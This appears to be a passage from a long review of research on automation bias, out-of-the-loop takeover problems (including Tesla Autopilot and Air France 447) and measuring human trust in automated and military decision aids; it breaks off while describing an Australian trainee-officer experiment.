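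The claim about training is too strong, at least as a guide to practice, because a few minutes' teaching reduced commission errors in Skitka's crew experiment. She told one group that they could verify the aid's directives and another that they must. A third group also learned about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. The third group obeyed an average of 2.59 out of six false instructions, about a third fewer than the first group's 3.84, while the second group obeyed 3.31. The teaching did not reduce omission errors. The word "Verify", which appeared next to every directive on half of the screens, had no effect on either kind of error.

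This pattern makes sense if attention is the main problem. Operators can recall their training when they receive a false instruction, but nothing prompts them to recall it when an event goes unannounced. Training can therefore help them question the machine's recommendations more easily than notice what it has missed.

Competing tasks don't fully explain why operators stop checking. In the 1993 study, people monitored well when they had nothing else to do, but a 2017 review by Lyell and Coiera, which Jovchevski and colleagues discuss, found automation bias in medical work with only one task, such as looking for cancer on a scan. The kind of check may explain the difference. Seeing that a gauge is in the red takes a glance, whereas checking a computer's reading of a scan means repeating most of the radiologist's work, so *c* is high even when there is no competing task.

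Parasuraman and Manzey also noted that people become more biased when an aid recommends a specific action than when it only helps to analyse the situation. On the four-stage grid, these aids belong to the choosing and analysing stages respectively. A designer who wants the person to keep thinking has some reason to automate the analysis but leave the choice to the person, and accept slower decisions.

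### Who is to blame for a missed check?

Psychologists have explained automation bias in two ways. Skitka and Mosier attribute it to operators saving mental effort, while others attribute it to operators trusting the machine too much. Jovchevski and colleagues argue that these are two kinds of behaviour that deserve different moral judgements.

In *weak automation bias*, a person follows the machine, or its silence, without looking at accessible evidence that contradicts it. In an experiment by Lyell and colleagues, for example, 120 final-year medical students prescribed drugs with a simulated computer system. In the simpler cases, wrong advice from the system increased omission errors by a third and commission errors by two thirds compared with no advice, partly because students looked up less of the information that would have exposed the mistake.

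In *strong automation bias*, the person notices the contrary evidence but follows the machine anyway. Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 pathologists to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples, first alone and then with AI advice. In 67 of 560 cases, the pathologists dropped their own estimate for a conflicting one from the AI. The change improved accuracy 29 times and reduced it 38 times. Time pressure made the errors from harmful changes larger, but it did not make those changes more common.

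Jovchevski and colleagues consider weak bias a form of negligence. The doctor who did not look should have known better, given the job and the available evidence. Strong bias is a form of deference, in which the person treats the machine's judgement as more credible because it comes from the machine. They think this is wrong for different reasons, as it interferes with the person's autonomy and neglects a duty to exercise human judgement when the stakes are high. However, they accept that deference may be rational when a system reliably outperforms people at something people cannot verify.

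Jovchevski and colleagues argue that trust is miscalibrated when it exceeds what the system can do, however unsure the person feels. This responds to the objection that the pathologists were being sensible, since a doctor who is unsure of an estimate and has seen the AI do well may reasonably prefer its answer. In their example, a loan officer thinks an applicant with an irregular income is probably creditworthy, but lacks confidence. The officer knows that the AI learned from data with too few such applicants, and still accepts its high-risk label because it has usually been accurate.

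The loan officer is a convincing case of bias because of what the officer knew beforehand, but Jovchevski and colleagues put too much weight on the decision being wrong. Someone who always follows a machine that is right 99 times in 100 will be wrong once without being biased, and would be foolish not to follow it if their own record was worse. For the same reason, the 38 harmful changes do not each show a biased pathologist. They are still worrying as a group, because the pathologists chose when to defer to the machine and were wrong more often than right when they did.

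An experiment by Klingbeil and colleagues gives clearer evidence of strong bias, though in a game with little at stake. Players had to predict whether a partner would cooperate. Of those who had judged the partner very likely to refuse, 6% chose to cooperate when they received no advice, and 44% did so when advice labelled as coming from an AI encouraged it. Advice labelled as coming from an expert had no significant effect.

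The distinction is useful in an accident inquiry because the two kinds of bias call for different questions. An investigator who suspects weak bias should ask whether the person could realistically have checked. Evidence counts as accessible only if someone with the right expertise can recognise the conflict without unreasonable effort. If the employer set a workload that left no time to check, Jovchevski and colleagues would not call the error automation bias at all, and the blame moves to the employer. The rule about the burden of checking leads to a similar conclusion. Skipping a check that was not worth making is not negligent, even if that check would have prevented a death.

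An investigator who suspects strong bias should ask why the person deferred to the machine, because the reason may have little to do with trust. In a survey of Canadian judges and lawyers, many doubted that software for predicting reoffending was reliable but preferred to use it because it lowered the personal and professional risk of their decisions. American doctors who prescribe against the advice of a system called NarxCare risk a reputation for overprescribing, and possibly their licences. In these cases the person who decides faces different losses from the person harmed by an error, so a doctor can judge the system's reliability accurately and still follow its advice.

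Organisations can defer to machines as well. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) gives the example of the UK Post Office, whose faulty accounting system led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 people who ran local branches. Those in charge preferred to believe that hundreds of them had stolen money, despite substantial evidence of errors in the system.

### Tesla's Autopilot

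With Tesla's Autopilot, ordinary drivers took on the same monitoring task that pilots and pathologists perform as professionals. Its Autosteer feature is driver assistance at level 2 of SAE's six levels. The car can steer, but the driver remains responsible for driving and is therefore a human on the loop.

In 2016, Jon McNeill, then Tesla's president, tried Autopilot in a Model X. In an email that Kahn and colleagues quote, he wrote, "I got so comfortable under Autopilot that I ended up blowing by exits". He had been busy with emails and calls, which he said he knew was "not a recommended use". Few drivers could have known more about the product's limits. Within weeks, a driver died in the first fatal American crash involving Autopilot, after the system failed to distinguish a white trailer from a bright sky. The driver had ignored several alerts to keep his hands on the wheel.

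A calculation with invented numbers shows why good experiences mislead drivers. Suppose a car makes one potentially fatal mistake in 10,000 hours, an attentive driver would catch 80% of such mistakes, and a fatal crash counts as a loss of $10 million. An hour of watching then prevents an average loss of $800, which is more than almost anyone would gain by spending that hour on email. But someone who drives 300 hours a year would wait 33 years on average to see such a mistake, and until then every journey would seem to confirm that watching is pointless.

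The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, examined nearly a thousand crashes and opened more than 40 investigations into accidents in which Autopilot features were reportedly in use. It found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable driver misuse apparently played a role, and concluded that Autopilot's design did not do enough to keep drivers engaged. These findings show that failures of monitoring contributed to deaths, but determining whether Autopilot is more dangerous than ordinary driving would require crash rates per mile under similar conditions.

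Foreseeability matters in deciding who is to blame for a crash. Kahn and colleagues point out that Americans often hold the driver responsible, and that a widely quoted statistic attributes 94% of crashes to human error alone. A driver who reads email on a motorway is negligent by almost any standard. But if a manufacturer can predict that many drivers will do this after enough uneventful miles, it can also design for it, and the driver's negligence does not excuse failing to do so.

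Tesla's Autopilot, like an aircraft autopilot, needs supervision. Pilots learn this in training, whereas Tesla drivers may receive a new feature through a software update with some written notes. Kahn and colleagues cite research in which drivers began to misuse assistance systems after only a few trips, and a study in which people who first used a capable system carried their trust over to other systems that might be less capable. They also criticise Tesla's marketing of its "Full Self-Driving Capability", which suggested that the car might drive itself when the feature was still driver assistance. They propose a standard of understanding that users would have to meet.

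Tesla recalled two million vehicles in December 2023, acknowledging that the controls on Autosteer might not be enough to prevent misuse in some circumstances. A software update made visual alerts more prominent, made Autosteer simpler to switch on and off, added checks when the driver engaged it, and eventually suspended the feature for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention. Drivers received no training, only a text summary they could skip, and they could also ignore some of the safety features.

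The alerts are the least promising part of the update, because the driver who died in 2016 had ignored alerts and Skitka's students ignored a reminder to verify. Suspension may work better than a warning because the threat of losing the feature gives the driver an immediate reason to watch, even if they have never seen the car make a mistake. In November 2024, Kahn and colleagues judged that the effect of the changes was not yet clear. NHTSA had opened a new investigation that April into both Autosteer and the update meant to fix it.

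## What happens when control returns to the human

An operator who has stopped checking a machine may still have to take over and fly the aircraft or run the plant when the autopilot disconnects or the computer's advice becomes plainly wrong. Researchers call a slow or wrong response in this situation the *out-of-the-loop problem*.

### Bainbridge's ironies

The best-known account of the problem is Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which is mostly about industrial plants. Bainbridge observed that designers who think people are unreliable try to remove them, but leave them the tasks "which the designer cannot think how to automate". In a typical plant, the computer handles steady running, which is the easy part of the job, and the operator handles unusual faults, which automation has made harder to deal with.

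Automating the easy part of the work also takes away the operator's practice. An experienced operator can bring a plant smoothly to a new level with a few adjustments, while a beginner repeatedly overshoots and corrects. Someone who has only watched for a long time may control the plant like a beginner, and has to take over when something has already gone wrong and the job requires more skill than usual.

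Knowledge fades with disuse too, and Bainbridge doubted that classroom teaching could replace what was lost. She reported a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation would never acquire. Her final irony was that the most successful systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators rarely have to intervene.

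Bainbridge drew on earlier studies for her argument but did not test it herself. Later experiments have tested parts of it and suggest that a takeover can go wrong because the person has lost track of the situation, lacks the skill, or has too little time.

### Losing track of the situation

Manual operators sometimes came to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. According to Bainbridge, they were working out what the plant would do next and how they would respond, which takes longer than reading the dials. Managers who wanted operators to pay attention made them keep a log, but found that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

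Endsley and Kiris (1995), in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, tested the effect with a navigation task. Participants made decisions with an expert system that left some of them more control than others, and then the system failed. Low awareness of the situation was associated with slower decisions after the failure, and participants who had kept more control lost less awareness. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was a shift from active to passive thinking. For example, a driver who accepts a route from a computer instead of working it out may not know why the alternatives were worse.

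Automation can also free people to think ahead. Bainbridge cites an experiment by Johannsen and Rouse in which pilots using an autopilot said they planned less in abnormal environmental conditions but more in an aircraft emergency, presumably because they no longer had to steer. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, note that studies of partly automated cars also disagree, with some finding an unsuitable mental workload and others finding about the same workload as in manual driving.

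### Losing the skill

Airline pilots seem to keep their manual skills much better than their reasoning skills, although Bainbridge expected both to fade. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator and took away the automation in steps. With the autopilot off, the pilots steered by hand but still followed the flight director, which computes the manoeuvre. With the flight director off as well, they had to work out the manoeuvre from the instruments. Finally, as Inside Science describes, they lost the remaining aids and had to keep track of the aircraft's position and route in their heads.

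The pilots' instrument scanning and hand-flying held up well, even among those who said they seldom practised. They had more trouble tracking their position without a map display, deciding which navigation step came next, and recognising failed instruments. Casner called maintaining the mental picture "flat-out intellectual work". Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was on tended to do worse at these tasks, which fits Endsley and Kiris's explanation.

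The study tested each pilot at only one point in their career, so it could not measure decline directly. Some pilots may never have been good at navigating without a map. But research from the 1970s found a similar pattern in pilots who had stopped flying for a while. They kept well-learned control skills, but their memory for procedures and their spatial awareness deteriorated within months.

### Running out of time

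A takeover can succeed only if

n + u + a < T

where *n* is the time the person needs to notice the problem, *u* the time to understand it, *a* the time to act, and *T* the time left before the damage is done. Suppose a pilot needs 2 seconds to notice a fault, 20 to understand it and 10 to correct it. Those 32 seconds are fine if the fault takes five minutes to become dangerous, but useless if it takes 15 seconds. Lost awareness makes *u* longer and lost skill makes *a* longer, so the same pilot could have managed the same fault in time after a morning of flying by hand.

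Bainbridge suggested different designs depending on how soon someone must act after a failure. If the process can run safely without intervention for several minutes, a person has time to work out what is happening. For faster failures, operators can gain time with a response they have practised until it is automatic, which requires frequent sessions in a realistic simulator. If the failure takes only seconds, an automated system has to respond. If engineers cannot make that system reliable and the consequences of failure would be unacceptable, she thought they should not build the plant. A plant operator can often shut the process down, but a pilot must keep the aircraft flying while looking for the fault.

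### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. The aircraft measured its airspeed with pitot probes, small tubes that face into the airflow. Its flight computers normally applied flight envelope protection, which prevented a stall, the loss of lift when the wing meets the air at too steep an angle. Pilots recover from a stall by lowering the nose. If the computers lost reliable speed data, they switched to alternate law, a set of rules without flight envelope protection.

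The table follows the sequence in the *Final Report* (2012) by the BEA, the French accident investigation agency. Times are in UTC, and the last column relates each step to the three causes of a bad takeover.

| Time | What happened | Cause of the bad takeover |
|---|---|---|
| About 02:02 | The captain left to rest, and two co-pilots took over the flight | None yet |
| 02:10:05 | Ice had probably blocked the probes, and the speed readings disagreed. The autopilot disconnected, followed by the automatic thrust, and the computers changed to alternate law | Time: the pilots had to fly by hand without notice |
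| Next few seconds | The flying pilot corrected a roll and pulled the nose up. Two brief stall warnings sounded | Skill: the inputs were too large for high altitude |
| 02:10:16 | The other pilot said that they had lost the speeds, and mentioned alternate law | Awareness: he had noticed the fault, but the crew did not begin the procedure for it |
| 02:10:51 | A stall warning began that lasted 54 seconds. The flying pilot kept the nose up, and the aircraft peaked at about 38,000 feet before falling | Awareness and skill: the crew did not recognise the stall or lower the nose enough to end it |
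| About 02:11:40 | The captain returned. The aircraft was falling at about 10,000 feet a minute, and the stall warning stopped | Awareness and time: he had to understand a situation that he had not seen develop |
| 02:14:28 | The recording ended as the aircraft hit the sea | Time: none remained |

Complacency explains little of this, because the crew noticed the fault within a few seconds (*n* in the formula), but *u* never ended. The speed readings disagreed for less than a minute, and the aircraft could still fly. BEA concluded that the crew neither identified the stall nor connected the loss of speed readings with the procedure for that failure, which was to hold a set pitch and thrust.

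The stall warning made the situation harder to understand. When the measured speed was very low, the computers treated the data on the wing's angle as invalid and silenced the warning. When the flying pilot later lowered the nose, the readings became valid again and the warning returned, so the right action seemed to cause the stall. Better awareness by the pilots might have overcome this, but it was also a design fault.

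The evidence for *lost* skill is weaker. According to AVweb's summary of the findings, *Air France Flight 447 Final Report*, the crew had not been trained to fly by hand at high altitude with unreliable airspeed, so they could not have lost that skill through disuse. The accident is therefore a better fit for Bainbridge's worry about a generation that never acquired the skills than for her point about experienced operators who lose them.

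Some of the causes arose long before the flight. Airbus and Air France knew that the probes were prone to icing and had begun modifications, but had not yet made them on this aircraft. European regulators had recognised that such icing was serious but had not made new probes compulsory. Other crews had lost their speed readings and landed safely, so the sudden handover did not make a crash inevitable. This crew had 46 seconds between the autopilot disconnecting and the long stall warning to deal with a fault they had not practised for.

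### Does more automation make failures worse?

One accident cannot show whether a less automated aircraft would have been easier to take over. In 2014 Linda Onnasch and colleagues looked for a general pattern in 18 experiments, each comparing at least two degrees of automation. They ranked the designs in each experiment from least to most automated, ranked the results, and measured how well the two rankings agreed.

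Their measure was Kendall's tau (τ). Without ties, τ is the number of pairs in the same order minus the number in the opposite order, divided by the total number of pairs. Three designs make three pairs, so if two agree and one disagrees, τ = (2 − 1) ÷ 3 = 0.33. A value of +1 means the most automated design always did best, and −1 means it always did worst.

| Measure | Number of studies | Average τ with degree of automation |
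|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance by hand after it broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload, as participants rated it | 12 | −0.24 |

More automation improved routine performance but made people perform worse when they had to take back control. Researchers call this the *lumberjack effect*, because taller trees fall harder. The results for workload and situation awareness were borderline statistically significant.

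The pattern was much stronger in six studies that compared automation that helps people analyse a situation with automation that chooses an action for them. In these studies, τ rose to +0.68 for routine performance and fell to −0.90 for performance after a breakdown. Onnasch and colleagues suggested that people who choose actions themselves stay aware enough to cope when the automation stops. They advised designers who are seriously worried about takeovers to leave people some part in choosing and carrying out actions.

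That advice is plausible, but the figure of −0.90 is less certain than it looks. Only two of the six studies appear to have measured manual performance after a failure, and both came from the Berlin group that helped to write the review. The wider sample also includes contrary evidence. *Level of Automation Effects on Performance, Situation Awareness and Workload* (Endsley and Kaber, 1999) examined whether intermediate levels of automation would keep operators involved and reduce out-of-the-loop problems. Its results were complicated, and in the 2014 analysis they show almost no overall relation between the degree of automation and performance after a failure.

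Rankings also leave out the size of each effect, which a buyer needs to know. If automation fails on a fraction *q* of occasions, gains *G* each time it works and loses *H* each time it fails, it is worth having when (1 − q)G > qH. A design that saves £10 a flight but adds £1 million to the cost of a failure pays for itself only if it fails less than about once in 100,000 flights. Both τ values could stay the same if *H* were £20 instead of £1 million.

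### The dispute over realistic work

Fourteen of the 18 experiments used students, and only three used experts. One of those three, a study of air traffic controllers by Metzger and Parasuraman, found no effect of the degree of automation on routine performance or recovery from failure.

In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) tested licensed crews in a full-scale nuclear power plant simulator. The crews carried out test procedures by hand or with one of three degrees of automation. More automation did not significantly change their workload or handling of a failure, but their situation awareness increased. The researchers concluded that designers of complex systems should be careful about relying on results from simple tasks.

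Onnasch and three co-authors objected in their reply, *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (2020), that the computer never failed. A valve in the plant failed to close, but the automated procedures kept working. More automated help might well improve the crew's response to a faulty valve, but the lumberjack effect concerns what happens when that help stops or is wrong.

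They also questioned the measure of awareness. Operators were asked which readings mattered, but an operator can know that a valve's position is important without knowing whether the valve is open. The experiment did not measure routine performance, so it could not show a trade-off between routine work and failures. It had only eight crews in each ordering of the conditions, perhaps too few to detect a difference. When asked directly, the operators reported more out-of-the-loop problems with more automation.

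Jamieson and Skraaning replied that no measure of situation awareness has enough validation in process control, so the same complaint would apply to any study. They also argued that a null result can be informative, since they suspect that the effect is trivially small outside the laboratory. In earlier work, they had argued that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones, which would make predictions from laboratory tasks unreliable no matter how many experiments researchers pool.

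The objection about the valve is the most damaging, because the crews never had to take over from the computer and the experiment therefore provides little evidence about takeovers. It does show that trained people can still understand what their plant is doing under a high degree of automation, while the automation works. Jamieson and Skraaning are also right that the evidence for the lumberjack effect comes mainly from novices, who lack the skills that could fade and the experience that could protect them.

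Skraaning and Jamieson (2024) argued in *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* that experimenters define failure either too narrowly or too broadly. In many experiments, an aid simply stops or gives a wrong answer for no visible reason. In real accidents, the automation may work as designed but act on bad sensor data, as the software on the Boeing 737 MAX did. Kanaan and Donmez (2024) reviewed experiments on automated driving and found only two with systemic failures of this kind.

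Air France 447 falls between the two definitions. The autopilot disconnected as designed because its data were bad, but to the pilots it just stopped working. Critics of the nuclear study would accept a sudden stop like this as a fair test of a takeover. An experiment in which licensed crews lose their computer without warning would do more to settle the dispute than more debate about the valve.

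### Remedies

Some direct evidence supports leaving part of the task to the person. *Task Partitioning Effects in Semi-Automated Human–Machine System Performance* (2014) compared manual control, full automation and a division in which the computer found and identified a target and the pilot decided whether to release the weapon. Pilots responded faster on a monitoring task when they kept the release decision than under full automation. The monitoring task measured alertness during normal operation, so the result does not show that pilots would also take over better after a failure.

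Slides from a 2021 event at the National Academies recommended a lower degree of automation, with systems that help people diagnose problems instead of making decisions, but warned that this also reduces the benefits of automation. If the automation almost never fails and the person would rarely recover in time anyway, a less automated design may do more harm through ordinary errors than it prevents in emergencies.

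Better displays might avoid some of these problems. Mumaw (2024), in *Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures*, argues that human factors specialists should focus on showing crews what the automation is doing, both when it fails and when it works as designed but leads to danger. Several reviews have found that people can stay more aware and recover better from failures if a system explains its aims, its reasons and what it expects to happen. In many of these experiments, however, the machine gave bad advice because orders had changed or fog had come in. People in those situations have time to read an explanation, which the pilots of Air France 447 hardly had.

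Bainbridge also speculated that if a display makes everything obvious, an operator could end up with less understanding of the plant, because people remember information better when they have to think about it. The idea fits Casner and colleagues' finding that pilots had trouble without a map.

To keep skills from fading, Bainbridge proposed that operators control the plant by hand for a short part of each shift, or use a simulator if that is impractical. Casner's results suggest that flying by hand while following the flight director mostly exercises skills that pilots retain anyway, and that turning off the flight director and the map now and then would exercise the weaker ones. Casner and colleagues did not run a training programme to test this.

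Practice in recognising failures probably matters as well. People often miss the first failure of an automated system but detect later ones better, so trainers have good reason to let the first one happen in a simulator. Trainers cannot simulate a fault nobody has thought of, so Bainbridge wanted them to teach general strategies rather than specific responses for extreme situations. She thought it ironic to train operators to follow instructions and then rely on them for intelligence.

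Another approach is to hand back control in stages. On Air France 447, the pilots had to take over steering and thrust within seconds, just as the protection against stalling disappeared. If the aircraft had held its pitch and thrust steady for another minute, which doesn't require an airspeed reading, the pilots would have had time to think. This is an inference from one accident, and staging could cause other problems. Bainbridge cites research showing that people need time to change from monitoring to controlling, even when they choose the moment themselves. They also need to know which tasks the computer still has. If the pilot thinks the computer is still holding the pitch when it has stopped, the pitch is left uncontrolled.

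## How trust is measured and calibrated

An operator's trust in a machine affects whether they check it, follow it or take over from it. Designers want that trust to match what the machine can do, so they need a way to measure it. The easiest way is to ask people how much they trust the machine, but their answers can differ a lot from how they use it.

### Trust, reliance and calibration

The much-cited review *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) treats trust as an attitude. A person who trusts a machine expects it to help them reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and they have something to lose. Reliance is acting on the machine's output. A driver who doubts the satnav but has no map may follow it through an unfamiliar city, relying on it without much trust.

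In *Trust in automation*, Lee and See argue that trust guides people's reliance on a machine when it is too complex, or the situation too unexpected, for them to understand it completely and work out when its outputs are sound. They say people come to trust a machine by reasoning, by analogy and by feeling. For example, an operator may trust a new radar classifier because it passed 10,000 test cases, which are good evidence of its accuracy, or, without good evidence, because it resembles an older one that worked or because the display looks well made.

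*Misuse* is relying on a machine in conditions that violate its design assumptions, and *disuse* is rejecting a machine that could do the job. Lee and See admit that this is a simplification, since people can rely on a machine to different degrees. For example, a pilot may let the autopilot hold the heading but glance at the altimeter every minute.

Trust is well calibrated when it matches the machine's capability, but trust that matches on average can still be badly wrong in particular conditions. Suppose a program identifies aircraft correctly 95% of the time in clear weather and 60% of the time in fog, and 70% of the aircraft appear in clear weather. Its overall accuracy is 0.7 × 95% + 0.3 × 60% = 84.5%. An operator who treats every identification as about 85% reliable is right on average, but trusts the program too little in clear weather and far too much in fog. Lee and See use the word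 *resolution* for how finely trust follows changes in capability. Trust also varies in how specific it is to one function. A fighter pilot may trust the software that prevents collisions with the ground but not the software that recognises targets.

### Why questionnaires and behaviour disagree

Trust is only one of many reasons why people do or don't rely on a machine. An overworked operator may follow advice they doubt because they have no time to check it. A skilled operator may ignore a machine they think is good because they can see the answer themselves. The Canadian judges and lawyers who doubted prediction software still preferred to use it because they were concerned about their own professional risk.

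Researchers also disagree about what trust questionnaires should measure. Some follow Lee and See and treat trust as an attitude, while others treat it as an intention to make oneself vulnerable to someone else, which is closer to behaviour. A questionnaire from 2000 has separate factors for trust and distrust, and another from 2017 follows Lee and See's framework. It is unclear whether the two measure the same thing.

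Some survey questions about trust are too general to predict how a person will use a particular machine. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with civilians of similar age and education. Both groups rated seven statements about AI, for example that it is exciting, sinister or dangerous. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average trust score was 0.61 for cadets and 0.59 for civilians. But when an aid advised them on identifying aircraft, the cadets changed their answers only a little more than half as often as the civilians. The trust score also did not significantly predict who would follow wrong advice from the AI.

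This isn't very surprising, because someone can want AI in daily life and still doubt a program that tells friendly aircraft from enemy ones. Responses to a more specific statement, that AI is on balance more accurate than humans, fitted the behaviour better. Agreement exceeded disagreement by 26.6 percentage points among civilians, while disagreement exceeded agreement by 6.9 points among cadets.

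Surveys of attitudes still help show what soldiers want from a system before an army buys it. Brookings' *Trust but verify* describes an experiment in which American troops' willingness to work with AI depended on technical, operational and oversight conditions. It also mentions a 2017 article reporting that soldiers trusted crewed aircraft over drones when troops on the ground were under fire, a finding that drone operators in particular disputed. Neither result measures how often a soldier would follow a bad recommendation.

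### Two measures of reliance

To measure reliance, researchers can look at cases where the person and the machine give different answers. Two shares are enough to describe what happens:

- *a* is the share of correct machine advice that the person accepts.
- *b* is the share of wrong machine advice that the person rejects.

There are four possible outcomes:

| | The machine is right | The machine is wrong |
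|---|---|---|
| The person accepts its advice | Correct use | Automation bias |
| The person rejects its advice | Algorithm aversion | Correct rejection |

Here, *a* is the number of correct uses divided by the number of cases in the middle column, and *b* is the number of correct rejections divided by the number of cases in the right-hand column.

Suppose an operator and a machine disagree about 100 radar tracks, each either friendly or hostile, and the machine is right about 70 of them. The operator accepts 56 of the 70 correct identifications and rejects 18 of the 30 wrong ones, so *a* = 56 ÷ 70 = 0.8 and *b* = 18 ÷ 30 = 0.6. The operator under-relies on the machine by rejecting 14 correct identifications (algorithm aversion) and over-relies on it by accepting 12 wrong ones (automation bias). Judged only by the overall acceptance rate of 68%, the operator would seem almost perfectly calibrated,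 because the machine is right 70% of the time.

Either measure alone is easy to maximise. Someone who accepts everything has *a* = 1 and *b* = 0, and someone who rejects everything has the reverse. Someone who accepts advice at random accepts the same share of right and wrong advice, so *a* = 1 − *b*, or *a* + *b* = 1. The amount by which *a* + *b* exceeds 1 therefore shows how well a person tells right advice from wrong, and is roughly a behavioural measure of resolution. In the example, this amount is 0.4.

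An operator whose acceptance rate matches the machine's reliability can still do worse than one who accepts all its advice. If an operator knows that the machine is right in 70% of disagreements, and so accepts 70% of its advice at random, the operator would be right in 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of them. Accepting everything would give 70%. Whether a team does better than its members would alone depends on *a*, *b* and how often the machine is right when the two disagree.

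The names of the outcomes do not show why a person accepted or rejected advice. Even a sensible person's decisions will sometimes fall in the automation bias cell, and someone may reject correct advice because they are confident in their own answer, not because they dislike algorithms.

*b* is also hard to measure in a reliable system. If a machine errs once in 1,000 outputs, researchers need about 100,000 outputs to observe 100 errors, and in war they may never learn which outputs were wrong. Experimenters therefore make the machine err more often. But people watch a machine differently when it often fails, so a high *b* in an experiment may not hold for a machine that has worked perfectly for a year.

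### Friendly or enemy aircraft

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide whether aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy. Kahn and Horowitz later gave the cadets the same task. Participants learned to compare wing taper, wing tip shape and tail shape, and practised on five aircraft with feedback and no time limit. They then had 7 or 10 seconds to identify each of ten more, some partly hidden.

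After giving a first answer, most participants received advice that they could accept or reject. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice came from an AI or a human analyst, whether that adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still being tested, and whether the advice was right. In the remaining trials, participants were told that their team could not reach them, and their first answer stood.

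People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Automation bias appeared among people with a little more background, then levelled off among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate what they know. On their account, people who know a little about AI believe they understand it, while those who know a lot have also learned where it fails.

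The upper end of this curve should be interpreted with some caution because the measure of background combined knowledge with experience and familiarity. Only 25 of the 9,000 people answered both knowledge questions correctly, so most of those with a high score must have earned it by using AI, hearing about it or having programming experience. The result shows more about exposure to AI than about technical understanding.

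Kahn and colleagues compared 236 West Point cadets, recruited from a compulsory course in international relations, with the 702 people in this sample who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

| | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Changed their answer after advice | 6.5% | 11.6% |
| Changed it when the adviser was extensively tested | 8.5% | 11.7% |
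| Changed it when the adviser was still being tested | 4.6% | 11.4% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of easier trials | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Did not follow correct AI advice, as a share of easier trials | 44.4% | 45.1% |
| Predicted chance of following AI advice when it was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |

In the same paper's summary statistics, the share of changed answers is 14% for cadets and 23% for civilians. The paper does not explain why these figures differ from its other figures, but the ratio between the groups is similar in both sets.

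The cadets were clearly less likely to follow wrong advice. The predicted figures in the last row are adjusted for practice scores, AI background, attitudes, age and sex, so the cadets' greater skill does not obviously explain the gap. But five practice aircraft measure skill only roughly, and the civilians, whose 52% was barely better than guessing, had more reason to take advice.

The aversion figures probably do not support Kahn and colleagues' conclusion that people reject correct advice far more often than they follow wrong advice. The figures seem to be shares of all the easier trials with AI advice, and about half of that advice was right. A rate of 45% would then mean that people failed to switch to correct advice about nine times in ten. But the count probably includes trials in which the first answer was already right, so people had no reason to switch.

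The last row has a milder version of the same problem, because some first answers were wrong in the same way as the advice. Excluding those trials would raise both figures, and each would then equal 1 − *b*. The published totals do not give *a* or *b* for either group.

Kahn and colleagues put most weight on the cadets' response to testing. Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested, whereas the description made little difference to civilians. The cadets' response would normally be sensible, since testing is good evidence of reliability. In this experiment, however, the researchers chose at random whether the advice was right, so on a question with two answers even a "tested" adviser was no better than guessing. The cadets could not have known this, but the design favoured people who kept their original answers, because a group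 that ignored every adviser would have made no errors of automation bias.

### Approving a strike

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), published in the Journal of Conflict Resolution, is about higher-stakes decisions. Its abstract, reprinted in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), describes two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. The researchers built a replica of a real decision-support system for targeting and tested how it affected decisions in combat scenarios. A University of Haifa page, *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, appears to be about the same project. It describes a planned experimental survey in which military personnel would assess intelligence from either an AI or human analysts.

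Shereshevsky (2026), one of the researchers, reports in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* that participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from intelligence officers than when it came from the system. The gap was widest for strikes that would cause a lot of collateral damage, and it disappeared when participants received more detailed information. The abstract is slightly more cautious, stating that explanations *reduced* aversion and led people to evaluate recommendations more thoughtfully.

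Shereshevsky uses the result against lawyers and ethicists who assume that commanders will rubber-stamp whatever an AI recommends. He is right that many of them assumed this without evidence. He also describes the research as a single study with clear limitations. An important limitation here is that the main result measures approval rather than accuracy. If people approve 60% of strikes recommended by an AI and 70% of the same strikes recommended by an officer, they prefer the officer, but they may still be approving too many strikes from both.

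"Algorithm aversion" may be the wrong name for what the researchers found. The term usually means rejecting automated advice that is better than one's own judgement, and an approval rate cannot show whether the advice was better. If a computer recommends bombing a building full of civilians, a soldier who hesitates may be right or wrong to do so. To tell which, researchers would need scenarios with known right answers, so that they could count correct and incorrect approvals separately.

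### Advice that made no difference

In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues tested whether soldiers would use such a system's advice at all. In 2024, 81 trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy each watched 12 video clips of about 20 seconds. They played the gunner of a remote weapon, protecting colleagues on a reconnaissance mission. An unknown person appeared in each clip, and the participant could click to shoot, but only after a "positive identification of hostile intent".

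The researchers varied details such as the person's clothes or sex, and whether the person held a weapon or a harmless object like a camera. Some clips had labels like those that object-recognition software produces, which could be right or wrong. A decision was correct if it followed the rules of engagement and the law of war.

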